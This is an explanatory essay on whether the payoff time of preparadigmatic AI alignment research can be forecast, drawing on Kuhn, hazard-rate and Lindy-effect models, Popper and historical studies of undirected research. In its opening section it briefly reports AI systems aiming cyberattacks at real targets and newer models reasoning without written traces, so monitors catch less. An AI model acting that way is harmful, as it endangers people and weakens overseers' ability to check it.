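# Can anyone predict when preparadigmatic research will pay off?

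## What does it mean to predict when preparadigmatic research will pay off?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The field has many research agendas, each a connected programme of work with a stated goal and an account of how the work would reach it. Some agendas aim to build tools for today's systems, such as monitors that catch a model misbehaving. Others aim for a theory of what goals and agents are, which nobody yet has. Researchers often call the field preparadigmatic, meaning that they do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

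Many of the same people expect to run out of time. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI with some stated, transformative capability will arrive, and some current timelines are short. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks AI agents smarter than any living human may exist within a couple of years. Someone who takes that seriously and has a career or a budget to commit would want to know which of two agendas will be ready first and whether either will be ready soon enough. They need to predict the payoff time, which is the time from now until a line of research yields a result someone can use for its intended purpose.

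Research groups already act on guesses about when preparadigmatic research will pay off. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, spent years on the long-term goal of understanding a network's mechanisms completely by breaking it into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a substantial shift towards work that the team expects to help AI safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about need: newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning catch less, and AI systems have already aimed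 cyberattacks at real targets. But the decision also seems to include a judgement that some interpretability work can help within 18 months and that complete understanding probably cannot.

### Dates, distributions and rankings

People forecast payoff times in three forms, the most familiar of which is a date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme put together. It had "moderate confidence" in the goal and reached it in October 2026.

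A probability distribution over payoff times carries more information than a single date. For every length of time t, it gives P(T ≤ t), the probability that the payoff time T is at most t, and it can assign some probability to the agenda never paying off. Someone might say 10% within three years, 40% within ten, and 30% never. This form suits a person with a deadline, who needs to know the probability that the result will arrive in time.

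A ranking is the least informative kind of forecast, since it gives only the order in which agendas will pay off, perhaps with a probability attached. But a ranking can be right even when the predicted dates are badly wrong. If a forecaster expects agenda A to pay off in 5 years and agenda B in 10, and they take 20 and 40, both dates are off by a factor of four but the order is correct. A correct ranking may still not be useful, since both agendas would pay off too late if transformative AI arrived in four years.

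Forecasters can be good at this in different ways. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. Of the events a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance, about 30% happen. Another is ranking skill, the ability to say which of two things will come first, even if the predicted dates are wrong. It can be measured as the share of pairs a forecaster puts in the correct order, and guessing gets about half right. Both are judged against the base rate, which is how often, or how fast, similar things have happened before.

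Suppose that 10 of 100 agendas will yield something usable within five years, and three forecasters give each agenda a probability of being among the 10. Ann knows only the base rate, so she gives every agenda 10%. Bob knows no more than Ann, but he picks 10 agendas on a hunch and gives them 100% and the rest 0%. Carla has some insight. She gives 40% to each of the 20 agendas she finds promising and 2.5% to each of the other 80, and eight of her 20 pay off, along with two of the others. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

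| Forecaster | Brier score | Pairs in the right order (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, base rate only | 0.09 | 50% |
| Bob, confident hunches | 0.18 on average | 50% on average |
| Carla, partial insight | 0.07 | 83% |

Suppose Ann forecasts the base rate for every project. She is perfectly calibrated but has no skill at ranking projects. Bob adjusts the base rate using hunches that carry no information, and his error is twice Ann's. A forecast is noise if it does no better than the base rate. Sceptics allege that people who make payoff forecasts for preparadigmatic research do no better than Ann and usually do worse, as Bob does.

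Even Ann's position is hard to reach, because nobody has a list of 100 finished alignment agendas to count. A forecaster has to borrow a base rate from other fields, such as the rule of thumb that intellectually demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to settle into routine science. The forecaster then has to argue that alignment is similar enough to those fields.

### Why the end point is hard to state

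A paradigm, as Kuhn uses the word, is a concrete scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a community accepts as its model for further work. It is impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve.

The book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, describes what fields look like before they have a paradigm. Before Newton there was no generally accepted view of light. Some took it to be particles coming off bodies, others a modification of the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction between that medium and something the eye gave out. Each school stressed the observations its own theory explained best, and added ad hoc explanations for the rest or left them for later. Because there was no standard set of methods or phenomena that everyone had to use, each writer had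 to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments to build on. Electrical research in the early eighteenth century was much the same, with almost as many theories as important experimenters. Without a theory to sort the facts, all of them seemed about equally relevant, and people collected them nearly at random. Hardly any early writers mentioned that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, though electrical repulsion later proved fundamental.

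The disorder ended after some of the experimenters who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory, which became widely accepted although it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. On this account, a new paradigm beats its competitors on a few problems that practitioners have come to regard as acute, and is otherwise "largely a promise of success".

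Forecasters have something to hold on to once a field has reached this stage. Kuhn compares ordinary research within a paradigm to puzzle-solving: the solver can assume that a solution exists, and rules limit what may count as one. Eighteenth-century scientists failed for decades to derive the observed motion of the moon from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation. Still, they all knew what a derivation would be, and in 1750 one of them found it. Several of Coulomb's contemporaries predicted his law of electrical force before he had measured it. (The moon is also a warning, since a clear end point did not tell anyone in 1730 that the answer was 20 years off.)

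Before a field has its first paradigm, it is hard even to say what a forecast of success would be predicting. The problem may have no solution. Kuhn gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces come at random from two different boxes, and he doubts that curing cancer or securing a lasting peace is a puzzle at all, because these problems may not have solutions either. Competing schools also disagree about what would count as a solution, and their debates over standards "serve rather to define schools than to produce agreement". One person might therefore expect a research agenda to succeed in three years and another expect it never to succeed, only because they define success differently.

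DeepMind's interpretability team had a version of this problem in 2024 with sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The team reduced the approximation error that the splitting introduces, but Nanda and colleagues admit that they did not know how low the error had to go, or what a lower error would show about what the method could do. It was easier to predict when Anthropic would meet its jailbreak goal, partly because the goal included a test, a comparison with what the bug bounty had found.

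Defining payoff by use rather than by the field's approval removes some of the difficulty, since a Leyden jar holds its charge whichever theory of electricity is correct. This helps less in alignment, because much of the work is meant for AI systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can test the results on those yet. Ordinary standards of success in AI research do not solve this problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream work, which optimises average performance on benchmarks, with alignment, which needs evidence about the worst cases. A method could do very well on benchmarks without providing that evidence.

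Scholars disagree about how far to trust the historical account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes a hostile reception among philosophers, who worried about its relativist implications. The account rests on case studies and does not give sharp dates, even in retrospect. For example, the chapter places the point when electrical researchers could take their foundations for granted "sometime between 1740 and 1780".

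### Whether alignment is such a field

Dovetail is a group that works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are. Its wiki entry *Pre-paradigmatic* applies that label to both agent foundations and alignment in general, because researchers have no agreed concepts, theories and methods. The entry adds that they do roughly agree on the cluster of problems they want a paradigm for. Some critics of the label go further, arguing that Kuhn's physicists could disagree about what it means to explain something, whereas alignment researchers want a particular artefact, a safe and beneficial superintelligence, and are confused only about how to get it.

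That probably overstates the agreement. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats alignment as a relation between two things and finds three different ideals called alignment. Each ideal requires different properties before one thing counts as aligned with the other, and the ideals may be in tension. If the paper is right, researchers share a topic more than a goal.

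In interpretability, the same book has led people to opposite conclusions about whether the field has a paradigm. Lee Sharkey, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), argues that it has had one from the start, because it inherited its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks. Researchers who look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, for example, are doing what Hubel and Wiesel did with real neurons in 1959. Sharkey thinks this paradigm is now in crisis, which is different from not having one. He concedes that the answer depends on framing, and that interpretability seen as a branch of machine learning could well be preparadigmatic. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) describes a hypothetical observer who measures a quantity, evidently entropy, that rises when a system gets warmer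 and when two gases mix. Lacking the concept of entropy, the observer concludes that the quantity must stand for several unrelated things.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, believes that people who call a field preparadigmatic often draw the wrong lesson from the label. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had advised that researchers in such a field must spend a lot of effort explaining their frames and agendas, since spreading ideas is a step towards a paradigm. Kwa replies that a paradigm comes from solving problems that everyone considers important, including people with other approaches, and not from averaging researchers' views. He recommends that researchers find out which problems matter to people as far apart as Nate Soares and David Bau, and then attack those problems with their own methods. This fits the story of Franklin and the Leyden jar, and it gives forecasters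 an event whose date they can try to predict without relying on the standards of a single school.

One alignment researcher also objects on sociological grounds. Despite reading widely, this researcher reports meeting the claim that the whole field is preparadigmatic almost exclusively on rationalist and effective altruist forums, and in courses and agendas written by effective altruists. These two overlapping communities supply much of the concern about advanced AI. The researcher says that posts on these forums that use an existing framework to design a mechanism get few votes, and that funders who ask for preparadigmatic research give grantees a reason to keep their work preparadigmatic. The researcher writes such posts and so isn't a neutral observer, but the incentive seems real. It doesn't show that the field has shared standards, however. The researcher accepts that work the wider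 machine learning field doesn't recognise may be paradigmatic inside its own "tribe", and a field of several tribes, each with its own paradigm, is very close to Kuhn's description of optics before Newton.

The label "preparadigmatic" fits some agendas much better than others, so asking for one verdict on the field is probably a mistake. A forecaster can instead ask, for each agenda, whether there is a result that people outside it would accept as success.

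### The sceptical case and two replies

Nanda and colleagues advise interpretability researchers to check their work often against concrete tasks, but they also raise an objection to this advice that they think might be true. The payoffs of basic science may have heavier tails, and its most important insights may come from undirected exploration that nobody could have predicted. The objection combines two claims that need separate evidence, and sceptics usually add a third.

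The premise of heavy tails is that extreme values are common enough to dominate the total or the average. If research behaves like this, the typical past case may be a poor guide to the next one. The premise of undirectedness is that researchers reach breakthroughs by following their curiosity rather than by carrying out a programme. Researchers' account of how their agenda will succeed would then be no evidence of when it will. The premise of hindsight is that contemporaries cannot recognise a breakthrough when it happens. A forecaster could then learn little from the present state of the work, and might not find out for years whether a forecast had come true.

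These premises can fail separately. For example, unplanned discoveries might still arrive at a steady rate, and we could then estimate how many to expect in a decade without knowing what they would be.

People who still forecast payoffs have answered in two ways. Some have given up predicting dates and claim only that they can roughly rank research by how soon it will pay off. They say a monitor built on a technique that already works on current models will surely be ready before a complete theory of agency, and that a person can know this without knowing when the theory will come.

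Others argue that people can't choose research without predicting when it will pay off. Anyone who joins or funds an agenda in the hope of a result in time has acted as though it would pay off soon enough, so declining to give an estimate only hides it. Sceptics can accept this and still think the hidden estimate is worthless. But some common advice about AI safety requires people to judge which work is slow. It says to do the work that matters if AI comes soon, because if AI comes late there will be time for the slow work afterwards.

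## Do heavy tails make a payoff date unpredictable?

People who call research heavy-tailed may mean that a few discoveries account for a large share of the total value research has produced, or that a few problems take so long to solve that they dominate the average wait. Only the second claim directly concerns when research pays off, but most of the evidence is about the first.

It is easy to slide from one claim to the other. A post on the LessWrong forum about work on AI safety, *Our work is low skill expression*, advises the field to behave like a venture fund, which makes many bets, loses most of them and lives off a few enormous wins. The author adds that such funds rightly commit for a decade without reacting to early results, because "interim signals mean little". Heavy-tailed returns do support making many bets. They don't show that interim signals mean little, since a company could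 meet every milestone on time and still turn out to be worth nothing or billions. (The author has a separate reason for distrusting such signals, which is that American analysts in the Vietnam War watched their statistics improve while their side lost.)

### How unequal the value of research is

Citations are the usual measure of a paper's value, mainly because they are easy to count. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (Bornmann, 2014) reports a study of some 15 million scientists. Fewer than 1% published something every year for 16 years, and that group accounted for 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. A single paper can also distort an average. Göttingen University once did well in a ranking based on mean citations because of one extremely highly cited paper.

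The standard model for this kind of inequality is a power law. Under a power law with exponent a, the share of items larger than x is proportional to 1/x^a. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, making x ten times larger makes items above it about 32 times rarer. Lower exponents mean heavier tails. At 2 or below the variance is infinite, and at 1 or below the mean is infinite too.

Citation counts are less extreme than this model is often taken to imply. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, tested it on 2.2 million articles from 27 fields and rejected it in 13 of them. In the other 14, it usually covered fewer than 1% of the papers, and the data mostly could not distinguish it from rival models. The exponents in those 14 fields ran from 2.2 to 3.7 on the definition above (3.2 to 4.7 on his), so even there the variance is finite. Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Distributions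 for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, also concluded that a power law does not suit papers from one subject and year. One of the two models that fitted better was the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed too, but its mean and variance are finite.

Money may be distributed more unequally than citations. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, had no good data on the returns to research, so they used cinema revenues as a stand-in, reasoning that films also depend on talent, hard work, investment and luck. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took more than $868 million and the hundredth-ranked film about $23 million. Over many years the top films' revenues fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. Films are a weak basis for conclusions about science, and the evidence from innovations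 themselves is mixed. Sornette (2007), in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, reports that the value of new drugs fits a power law with an exponent of about 2/3, which would make the mean infinite. However, a sample of about 800 valuable patents fitted a log-normal distribution and clearly did not fit a power law.

If the value of results follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, the top 1% of results hold about 22% of all the value. A decade that yields 20 results has an 82% chance of including none of that top 1%, so Sornette and Zajdenweber conclude that anyone who judges research by that decade will probably undervalue it. In one of their simulations, a country spends 1% of its national product on research every year and receives a random return drawn from a power law. Over the long run it gains about 1% a year, but research costs more than it returns in about three years out of five, and most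 of the growth comes from a few lucky discoveries. A stretch of several decades can look like a regular economic cycle, although the model contains no cycles.

If this is right, it is a strong argument against judging basic research by a few years of output and against predicting how much a given agenda will be worth. But on its own, it doesn't help a forecaster predict when results will come.

### Large results and long waits

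Sornette and Zajdenweber treat the size of discoveries and their timing as separate sources of uncertainty. In one version of their model, discoveries arrive at a constant average rate, regardless of when the last one came, and each has a value drawn from a power law. The total value per year fluctuates as wildly as before, even though the waits between discoveries are not heavy-tailed. In another version, the number of discoveries in a year also follows a power law. They had no firm data on discovery rates to help them choose between the two.

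Earthquake sizes follow a power law, but people can still put useful probabilities on when the next large one will come. For example, Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, used only the dates of Chile's earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more since 1906 to estimate a 56% chance of another before 2030.

Heavy-tailed value affects payoff times only through how valuable a result has to be, since more valuable results take longer to arrive. If discoveries arrive once a year on average and their values follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, those worth at least ten times the minimum come about every 32 years, and those worth at least 100 times the minimum about every 1,000 years. These waits are long, but their distribution is not heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed value should therefore worry someone whose agenda needs one of the great discoveries of the century more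 than someone whose agenda needs a tool that works.

### Why a date fails even without a heavy tail

The simplest assumption about how long a problem takes to solve is that the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a still-unsolved problem is solved, is constant. If it is 10% a year, the probability that the problem is still unsolved after t years is e^(−t/10), and the average wait is 10 years. The middle 80% of waits range from about 1 to 23 years.

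The best single guess is the median, about 7 years. It has roughly a one in five chance of being within two years of the truth, and will miss by 7 years on average. Further study of the agenda would not help, because the forecaster already knows everything there is to know about the process. A slower process is no easier to date, relative to the typical wait. The data in Hisano and Sornette (2012), *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not rule out a constant rate of proof of 1% a year, which would put the middle 80% of waits between about 11 and 230 years.

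Payoff can be easier to predict when the work consists of planned steps. Suppose an agenda needs four results in sequence, each with a constant hazard rate and an average wait of 2.5 years. The total still averages 10 years, but the middle 80% of outcomes narrows to between about 4 and 17 years, because quick steps tend to offset slow ones. Engineers can often list their steps in advance, but researchers in a preparadigmatic field are usually unsure what the steps are, so this advantage is probably small for them.

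### Waits that grow longer as they go on

If the hazard rate is constant, someone who has worked on the problem for 20 years can expect the same further wait as someone who started this morning. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this is the border case. If the hazard rate instead falls steadily over time, the waiting time is heavy-tailed and the expected further wait grows with the time already spent. This is the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. People usually discuss it for things they want to last, such as books in print, but an unsolved problem can display it too.

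The effect is simplest in the Pareto distribution, a power law with a minimum value. If its exponent a is greater than 1, the expected further wait after t years without success is t/(a − 1). With an exponent of 1.5, the expected further wait is 2t, which is 20 years after 10 years of failure and 40 years after 20. Each additional year without success then makes the expected payoff date three years later.

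The expected wait is a poor guide to the typical wait, though. With the same exponent of 1.5, someone who has already waited ten years has an even chance of success within about six more, and only a 19% chance of waiting longer than the expected 20 years. The mean is far above the median because a few waits are extremely long. With an exponent of 1, the median further wait equals the time already spent. The mean is infinite at any exponent of 1 or below.

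Ord points out that an expectation summarizes a distribution and never has to occur in the world, so the mean wait could be infinite even if every individual wait were finite. A forecaster who averaged past waits would find that the average did not settle down, because sooner or later a new wait would be long enough to pull it up.

### How ignorance produces a heavy tail

Nobody can yet check whether the payoff times of alignment agendas follow a Pareto distribution, but a simpler reason to expect a heavy tail is that the forecaster does not know the hazard rate.

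Suppose that half the problems of some kind are easy, with a hazard rate of 20% a year, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 2%, and nobody can tell them apart. A problem picked at random has a 36% chance of being solved in its first five years. If it is still unsolved after ten years, the chance for the next five is 17%, and after 20 years it is 11%. Each problem stays as hard as it was, but researchers solve most of the easy ones early, so one that survives for 20 years is very likely to be hard. Ord calls this winnowing.

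In this example the chance never falls below about 10%, because even the hard problems have a fixed rate. For a tail that keeps stretching, the forecaster has to allow for hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. The gamma distribution does this. It is a flexible family of curves over positive numbers, with a shape a and a second parameter b, and the average hazard rate it implies is a/b. If the hazard rate follows a gamma distribution, averaging over all the possible rates gives

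P(T > t) = (b/(b + t))^a

which for large t behaves like a power law with exponent a. Every process the forecaster is considering has a constant hazard rate, and yet the forecaster's distribution over payoff times is heavy-tailed. If a is 1 or less, it has an infinite mean.

After t years of failure the forecaster's distribution over hazard rates is still a gamma distribution, with the same shape and with t added to b, as Dorsch, in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out. Now suppose the forecaster starts out knowing almost nothing. One way to represent this is to set the shape to 1 and let b shrink towards zero, which treats all hazard rates as about equally likely beforehand. The chance of success in the next s years, after t failed years, is then

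s/(t + s)

A problem that has gone unsolved for 20 years has a 20% chance (5/25) of being solved in the next five, compared with 50% for a problem that has gone unsolved for five years. The LessWrong post concludes that people "cannot tell when it is time to pivot". On this model, years without success are weak evidence that a problem is hard.

Sevilla and Erdil reach the same formula from Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. When the rule is applied to time, its answer depends on the length of a trial. After ten years without an earthquake, the chance of ten more quiet years is 2/3 if a trial is a decade and 11/21 if it is a year. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 1/2, the value the formula gives.

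Ord describes another derivation of the formula, by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, which treats every order of magnitude of lifetime as equally likely and assumes that we are observing the thing at a random moment of its life. Gott applied the formula to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% intervals. The test was easy to pass, because the intervals allowed each play's remaining run to be anywhere from 1/39 to 39 times its current age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticizes Gott's rule along these lines, and also argues that most things have a known time scale, such as the length of a human life, which a forecaster should use.

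The objection matters because new information can thin a heavy tail that comes from the forecaster's ignorance. Suppose that researchers have put a total of 40 years into comparable problems and solved four of them, and that all these problems share one unknown hazard rate. For a forecaster who started from the same near-ignorance, the shape of the gamma distribution rises from 1 to 5. The expected wait for the next problem is now 10 years, and the middle 80% runs from about 1 year to about 23, almost the same as if the forecaster had known that the rate was 10% a year. So four solved cases would remove the infinite mean and most of the extra width, if forecasters could agree that the cases were comparable.

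The three models give quite different pictures of a problem that has already resisted for 20 years:

| Model | Chance of success within 5 years | Median further wait | Mean further wait | Middle 80% of further waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 10% a year | 39% | 7 years | 10 years | 1 to 23 years |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 28% | 12 years | 40 years | 1.5 to 73 years |
| Unknown hazard rate, shape 1 | 20% | 20 years | infinite | 2 to 180 years |

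### Probabilities by a deadline

The sceptics are right that no one should put much trust in a single date, and the table suggests that a heavy tail makes an already wide range several times wider. They are also right to distrust averages. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating all hazard rates of at least one in 1,000 a year as equally likely, then sees 20 years of failure. Her expected further wait is 68 years. If she had allowed rates down to one in 100,000 a year, it would be 159 years. She could not plausibly collect evidence that would show which minimum rate is correct, so she has no good reason to prefer either average.

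Her other numbers hardly change. The median further wait goes from 19 years to 20, and the chance of success within five years stays at 20%. Ord explains that the tail of such a distribution largely determines the expectation but has much less effect on the median and similar measures. For someone with a five-year deadline, it makes no difference whether an agenda that misses it would have succeeded in 60 years or in 60,000.

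Forethought's *Broad Timelines* makes a similar point about AI timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, yet he thinks there is only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then, and his middle 80% runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. No single year summarises this distribution well, but a planner can still use the probabilities it implies, which are 28% for arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after that.

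However, the estimated probability of a payoff by a deadline depends heavily on what the forecaster assumes about ordinary hazard rates, which is a more serious problem than the tail. Changing the shape of the gamma distribution from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 20% to 11%, and changing it to 2 raises it to 36%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule in effect adds one imaginary success to the record, which makes it too optimistic when little time has passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Two years into a search for a complete theory of agency, the rule would give a 50% chance of finding one in the next two years, which hardly anyone would believe.

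Another way of representing ignorance gives a much lower figure. A post from the Global Priorities Project suggests estimating the plausible range of a problem's difficulty and spreading belief evenly across its orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt notes in *Areas of endeavour* that expected benefits then grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. If the range is 1 to 1,000 years of work at a steady pace, then after 20 years without success, the chance of success in the next five is about 6%.

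Counting years instead of effort can also err in the other direction, by understating the chance of success. If work on a problem grows by 10% a year, most of the work is recent. If the hazard rate grows with the work, applying the formula to total effort instead of elapsed time gives a 42% chance of success in the next five years after 20 failed ones, about double the original figure. Ord shows that a heavy tail survives a hazard rate that rises in proportion to any power of time, but disappears if the rate grows exponentially. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how fast the field will grow as well as how hard the problem is.

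These assumptions put the five-year chance between 6% and 42%, so a forecaster who reports a single figure should also report the assumptions behind it. Still, none of these models justifies confidence in success within five years. Forecasters can also compare agendas whose expected waits are both infinite. Under s/(t + s), an agenda with five failed years behind it has a better chance of paying off by any given deadline than one with 20.

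## Are breakthroughs too undirected to be planned or dated?

A hazard rate lets a forecaster give odds on a discovery without understanding it, much as with an earthquake. Some sceptics think discoveries can't be forecast this way. They argue that nobody can foresee a new idea, because foreseeing it clearly would mean already having it, and that the people who find the most important ideas are often looking for something else.

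### What Popper's argument rules out

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued on logical grounds that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. If we could work out today what we will first know tomorrow, we would already know it today. Popper thought this applied to calculating machines as well as scientists, since neither can have its own future results in advance. Because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he concluded that no scientific method can predict the course of history either.

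Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, and the first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By describing the wheel, the first person has invented it, so nobody can invent it later.

This seems right about the content of a discovery, but a forecaster who couldn't describe the wheel could still easily have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for any method of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. Newton, who advised Parliament, doubted that a watch could do it, but John Harrison's watch did in the 1760s. Anyone in 1714 could have offered odds on a solution by 1750, and the half-degree test would have settled the bet.

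Popper ruled out only predictions that depend on the growth of knowledge, and predicting when research will pay off does depend on it. But his proof shows only that a predictor can't have the result early. It leaves open how likely it is that somebody will have the result by a given year. That probability may be impossible to estimate because it depends on ideas nobody has had yet, but the obstacle would then be a shortage of comparable cases rather than logic.

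The logical point does limit forecasts that name a particular answer. People can prove a conjecture only if it is true, so someone who thinks it 60% likely to be true can't consistently put the chance of a proof by any date above 60%. The same person can put the chance that somebody either proves or disproves it at 95%. A research agenda built on one idea is limited in the same way as the proof. If fully understanding neural networks requires that they break down into parts people can grasp, a forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that they do can give an agenda aimed at full understanding at most a 50% chance of ever succeeding as planned. The forecaster can give a higher chance to somebody finding a reliable way to catch a model lying, because any method would count.

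Popper's argument is strongest where people need a new concept just to state the goal. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, thinks this is the usual case. His retrospective on the field, *What just happened?*, relies on the idea that science progresses by developing insightful new concepts. If he is right about the theory of agency, a forecaster can still put a probability on "researchers will have a good theory of agency by 2035", but two people who give it 20% may have quite different events in mind.

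### Flexner, Polanyi and the case for leaving researchers alone

Sceptics also argue from history. Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made this case in "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge", a 1939 essay in *Harper's Magazine*. He recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Marconi, for radio. Flexner answered that Marconi was inevitable and that the credit belonged to two physicists who did not care about practical use. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in the late 1880s.

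The story is good evidence that nobody in 1865 could have planned radio. But by Flexner's own account the last step was inevitable, and it was also fairly quick. Marconi was sending signals by 1895, about eight years after Hertz's first detection. In 1892 the chemist William Crookes had already described wireless telegraphy in a magazine article and thought it well within reach. Nobody could have predicted how long it would take to get from Maxwell's equations to Hertz's sparks, but after that a well-informed person could have predicted radio's arrival quite well.

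Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in "The Republic of Science" (1962) that undirected research should work better than centrally directed research. He compares scientists to a group of helpers trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper took a share of the pieces and worked alone, they would achieve little, because few of the pieces in any one share would fit together. They do best working in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. Polanyi argues that a central authority can't improve on this, because the next steps depend on what the helpers have only just found. He concludes that one can kill or mutilate the advance of science but cannot shape it.

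Polanyi also recalls appearing with Bertrand Russell on a BBC radio programme in January 1945, where someone asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and within months the first atomic bombs exploded. Polanyi offers this as evidence that no one can foresee the uses of science. But on 30 December 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the US bomb project, had written to the Army's Chief of Staff that the first bomb of the simpler type should be ready about 1 August 1945. The Air Force dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August. Polanyi and Russell didn't know what the people closest to the work knew. The bomb also owed more to the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 than to relativity.

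Polanyi's jigsaw analogy suggests the same thing. His helpers have no master plan, but each can see which gap can now be filled. Research without central direction may therefore be fairly predictable a few steps ahead to the people doing it, though not to a government ministry.

### Three attempts to count

Flexner and Polanyi chose their own examples. Between 1966 and 1976, three American studies tried to use counts instead. Each traced some useful results back to the research behind them and measured how much of that research had been aimed at a practical goal.

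The Department of Defense was the first to study this question, because it wanted to know what its research money had bought. For Project Hindsight, 13 teams of scientists and engineers compared 20 weapons systems with the systems they had replaced, and listed the new pieces of research that explained the improvements. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported the results in 1966 and 1967. They counted 710 such pieces of research and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all had begun with a recognised need, usually a military one, and only 0.3%, or about two, came from undirected science.

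The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES, followed five innovations back through 341 events. The innovations were the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge. About 20% were mission-oriented research, and the remaining 10% were development.

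The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known of these studies in *Science* in 1976. They asked clinicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With about 140 consultants, they then went through thousands of papers and picked 529 that had been essential to these advances. In 41% of those papers, the researchers had not been aiming at a clinical problem.

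| Study | Results traced | How far back | Counted as undirected | Undirected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapons systems | About 20 years | Science with no practical need in view | 0.3% of 710 events |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | 50 years or more | Research done for knowledge alone | About 70% of 341 events |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 clinical advances | No fixed limit | Work without a clinical aim | 41% of 529 papers |

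Most of the gap between Hindsight and TRACES probably comes from the third column. Hindsight rarely looked further back than 1945, and because it compared each weapon with its predecessor, it left out any science the two had in common. Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations got no credit under this method, even for a missile that relied on them. In TRACES, nonmission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, just before the period Hindsight covered. Sherwin and Isenson knew about the problem, and wrote that undirected science had been of immense value over 50 years or more.

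Definitions matter a lot too. Comroe and Dripps counted a paper as clinically oriented if its author mentioned even a passing interest in diagnosing or treating disease. If they had instead counted papers on basic research, meaning research into how something works, the share would have been 62% of the same 529 papers. Choosing which papers were essential also required judgement. In 2003 Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the exercise for newborn intensive care, and found that between 2% and 21% of the underlying research was basic, depending on the method. They concluded that the 1976 study was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

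All three studies also started from successes, so none of them can show how often undirected research succeeds. Comroe and Dripps's 41% is consistent with undirected papers being either more or less likely than directed ones to become essential. Suppose 40% of essential papers were undirected. If 80% of all papers at the time were undirected, a directed paper was six times as likely as an undirected one to become essential. If only 20% were undirected, an undirected paper was almost three times as likely as a directed one to become essential.

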